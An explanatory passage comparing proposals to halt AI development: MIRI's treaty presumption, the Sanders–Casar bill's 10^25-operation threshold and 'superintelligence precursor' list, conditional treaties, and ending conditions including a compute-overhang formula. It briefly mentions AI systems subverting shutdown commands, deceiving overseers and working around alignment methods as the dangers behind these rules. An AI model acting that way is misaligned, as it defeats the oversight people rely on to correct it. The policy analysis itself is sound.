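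The draft avoids this argument by providing that any AI development that breaks the numerical limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's agency "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The treaty would treat a university that secretly trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP like a laboratory trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to establish how much compute the university used and whether it had permission.

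MIRI explains its approach by comparing it with the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording makes the designer's purpose part of the offence, and MIRI points out that it doesn't stop anyone from making the weapon by accident. MIRI thinks superintelligence could be created by accident, since nobody knows where the point of no return is, so a ban that depended on intent would not cover the case MIRI fears most.

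The presumption is unfair to the university, and it would be a poor basis for sending a scientist to prison. It is easier to defend as a rule between governments, because a country that wants to run a large weather model can ask for permission first. The presumption also doesn't cover runs below the limits, so in practice MIRI's ban on superintelligence relies on its ban on large training runs. If someone discovered how to create superintelligence with 10^21 FLOP, Article I would still forbid the result, but inspectors would have no compute limit to check against and would again have to judge intentions and capabilities.

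### The pause on "advanced AI"

The Sanders and Casar bill also has a measurable limit, but it applies to the temporary pause, not the permanent ban. According to The Standard, the bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations closes a gap in FLOP-based rules, because developers can do some calculations in whole numbers, which a literal count of floating-point operations would miss.

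This limit is ten times higher than MIRI's. During the pause, a company could train another DeepSeek-V3, which took a third of the operations this limit allows, and release it the same day. A company probably couldn't get around the limit by splitting the training into smaller runs, because the definition applies to the system and not to a single run. As with other such limits, it is unclear whether the count includes the operations that generate training data.

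The bill does not restrict anything below the limit or the continued use of systems already on the market. Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the limit applies regardless of a model's purpose. A drug-discovery model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would exceed it, and the sponsors' one-page summary lists no exemption for medicine, safety research or the armed forces.

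A released model above the limit would stay in use, but the bill forbids modifying or fine-tuning it during the pause. If users discovered that such a model helped people make poisons, the developer could filter its answers but apparently could not retrain it. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Developers normally remove a capability by fine-tuning, so supervised removal must either be exempt from the pause or wait until it ends.

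The secretary of the new department would adjust the limit every year. If algorithms improve at the usually estimated rate, the secretary would have to divide the limit by three each time to keep the pause equally strict. A secretary who disliked the pause could instead raise the limit to 10^27, which would exempt most of the industry without ending the pause.

The bill also has a category between advanced AI and superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Casar also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch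 for.

Common Dreams reports that employees of AI companies already worry that the newest models can trick the people overseeing them. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a part. A strict ban on the capacity to deceive would therefore cover many products that people use today, and Casar could not keep his promise about ChatGPT. If the department only treated characteristics like this as warning signs, the products could stay, but a developer would not know in advance which finding would lead to an order to stop.

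### What starts a halt

Most of the proposals would start immediately. The Sanders and Casar bill would take effect as soon as it became law, but that could take years. The Senate and House versions went to different committees, and Trump told the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence." If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Like MIRI's treaty, the bill would give companies a reason to hurry before it takes effect. Its pause would block only unreleased systems, so a company with a nearly finished model would benefit from releasing it before then, perhaps after less testing than it had planned.

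Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in a 2025 paper, countries would agree on a compute threshold above which AI development needs close oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and management. Development above the threshold could continue unless the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, in which case they could order a pause.

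A government that doubts the danger could sign this treaty, since it would lose little unless the institutes found something. The halt would also come when models were advanced enough for researchers to learn a lot about dangerous AI from them, which is the advantage Amodei sees in slowing down now instead of in 2023.

But the institutes would have to notice the danger in time. They would face all the problems of testing for destructive ability, and an audit of a finished model can only find a danger that already exists. "Unacceptable" also needs a definition that governments with different interests can apply. In a footnote to its draft, MIRI recommends against smaller steps that would keep open the option of a later halt. It thinks the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and is not confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

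If the evidence is inconclusive, development continues under the conditional treaty but stops under MIRI's. Nobody can yet measure the risk well, so any audit in the near future will most likely be inconclusive. The two treaties might therefore have opposite effects on the same model even if their supporters agreed on every fact about it.

Companies have also promised conditional halts. Sanders's office quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in similar circumstances. In early September, the senator's office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused some of their work, but each company decided for itself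 whether the condition applied.

In *Pause for Thought* (2023), a review of an online debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the proposals by timing and purpose. A "simple" pause stops everyone for a set period. A "surgical" pause waits until AI is close to dangerous, so that researchers can learn as much as possible, and lasts only as long as the leading developers can stop without losing their lead. A "regulatory" pause lets companies proceed once they satisfy a regulator. A "total stop" has no planned end.

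The Sanders and Casar bill combines several of these types. It begins like a simple pause, but has no set length, and becomes a regulatory pause when the department starts issuing approvals. The bill is a total stop for superintelligence.

### What ends a halt

The table lists the ending conditions in the main proposals.

| The halt lasts until | Proposal | Who decides | Could anyone show that the condition is met? |
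|---|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed | 2023 open letter | Nobody has to | Yes |
| About ten years have passed | Hardwired pause | The participating governments | Yes |
| Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI | Sanders's draft data-centre bill | Congress | Yes, although people may dispute whether the law is good enough |
| The new department has its staff and has set clear rules | Sanders and Casar bill | Probably the department, and then the courts | Mostly |
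| There is scientific consensus and public support | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Nobody specified | Partly, with surveys |
| Alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success | Scher and colleagues | The US and Chinese governments, in effect | Only for weaker AI |
| People know how to build it safely | PauseAI | Probably its international agency | Depends on the standard of proof |

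The main weakness of ending a halt on a fixed date is that the date isn't tied to the risk. The ten-year plan is meant to compensate by lasting long enough for safety research to make real progress. Nobody knows whether alignment will take four years or forty, so the governments would probably have to decide again in year nine. They would have more information by then, but there would also be a decade of better AI methods ready to use.

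The two conditions that depend on legislation or administration are also fairly easy to check, and they have the same weakness. Congress could pass a law, and a department could publish rules, without anybody having learned how to make AI safe. The Standard's account of the bill also uses the phrase "fully staffed". Large organisations nearly always have vacancies, so a court that read it literally might never let the pause end. A president would normally nominate the secretary, and a president who opposed the pause would have good reason to fill the posts quickly and approve undemanding rules.

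After this pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would still need a charter from the department, according to Stan. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. The ban on superintelligence has no ending condition, so only a new act of Congress could lift it. This makes the end of the ban easy to verify and leaves the decision to elected politicians, but it also means that even a complete solution to the alignment problem would not lift the ban by itself.

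The *Statement on Superintelligence* opposes lifting its proposed ban until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Meeting these conditions would permit an end to the ban but not require one. Consensus that superintelligence "will" be built safely is also a stricter condition than consensus that it can be. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory can build it safely and still doubt that the laboratories racing to build it will be careful.

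The statement does not name anyone to decide whether a consensus exists. An organisation could survey AI researchers and require, for example, that 90 per cent agree. It would have to decide whether to count employees of AI companies, who know the most about the systems but also own shares in the companies. Public support is easier to measure but depends heavily on how the question is worded, as the polls on a six-month pause showed. It is also unclear which countries' publics would have to agree, since Americans might support building a superintelligence that most of the world's population opposes.

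Demonstrated success in alignment is probably the condition most closely tied to the danger, but also one of the hardest to establish. Researchers can show that a method works on existing models, but they can't show that it works on a superintelligence without building one. A method might succeed for years on weaker models and then fail on a system that understands it and can work around it. A mathematical proof would help if researchers could state precisely what they wanted to prove. Otherwise, somebody has to judge how far the evidence from weaker systems extends, and people who think superintelligence could kill everyone will want to be much surer than people who don't.

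"Until we know how" is the same condition without a standard for judging when it has been met. Everyone can agree with it, including a company head who believes his engineers already know how, so it works as a slogan.

### Whether the end should depend on a condition

The best argument for an open-ended condition is that a fixed end date gives companies a reason to wait out the pause. A company that knows it can train again in six months will keep its engineers and buy more chips, and it can use them all at once when the pause ends. Alexander cites this accumulation, often called a compute overhang, as one reason almost nobody in the debate he reviewed defended a simple pause.

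A rough formula shows how large the jump could be. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows by a factor a each year, while g is again the yearly gain from better methods. If a pause of t years stops training but neither of these trends, the first run afterwards has the effect of a run that is

J = (a × g)^t

times larger than the last run before the pause. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, and 3 is the usual estimate for g. A six-month pause then gives a J of about 3.9, and a one-year pause gives 15. Without a pause, developers would have passed through several intermediate models on the way, and testers could have noticed new dangers in one model before the next arrived. After the pause, they might get only the last one.

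The fivefold growth might not continue during a training pause, because investors would have less reason to pay for chips, and a large training run also takes months. Companies would therefore not catch up fully or immediately. Still, a six-month pause on training alone could easily delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six months.

The longer a pause on training alone lasted, the larger the jump J would be when it ended. If chip production also stopped, a would be close to 1, but ten years at g = 3 would still multiply the effect of the available compute by about 59,000. If restrictions on research reduced g to 1.2, that factor would be about 6. A long halt can therefore end safely only if it also slows the other inputs, or if developers are allowed to resume in small steps. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill could allow such steps if the department approved modest advances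 first.

The main argument against open-ended conditions is that they may never be met, even if AI becomes safe enough. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). He thinks more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Safety might justify delaying those benefits by six months, but the losses grow every year, and nobody can say in advance how large they will become under an open-ended halt. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept those losses anyway, but for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, whether to keep waiting depends on how much another year would reduce that risk.

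Some institutions may also have reasons to prolong a halt or end it early, whatever the evidence. A regulator that alone decides whether the evidence is sufficient will be blamed for a disaster but not for a cure that arrives ten years late, so it has a reason to keep asking for more evidence. Companies whose approved products face no new competitors during the pause might quietly encourage the delay. A government that badly wants to win a race can instead claim that the condition for ending the halt has been met by announcing that its scientists have reached a consensus.

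Countries can also withdraw from a halt, as North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A halt that looks endless gives governments and companies more reason to leave or cheat than one with an end date, especially as the resources needed for training become small enough to hide.

One compromise would be a halt with a fixed term, say three years, that governments can renew if they find that the danger remains. Alternatively, the halt could continue until they find that the danger has passed. With the US and China each holding a veto, either country could end the first kind of halt by refusing to renew it, or keep the second kind going indefinitely.
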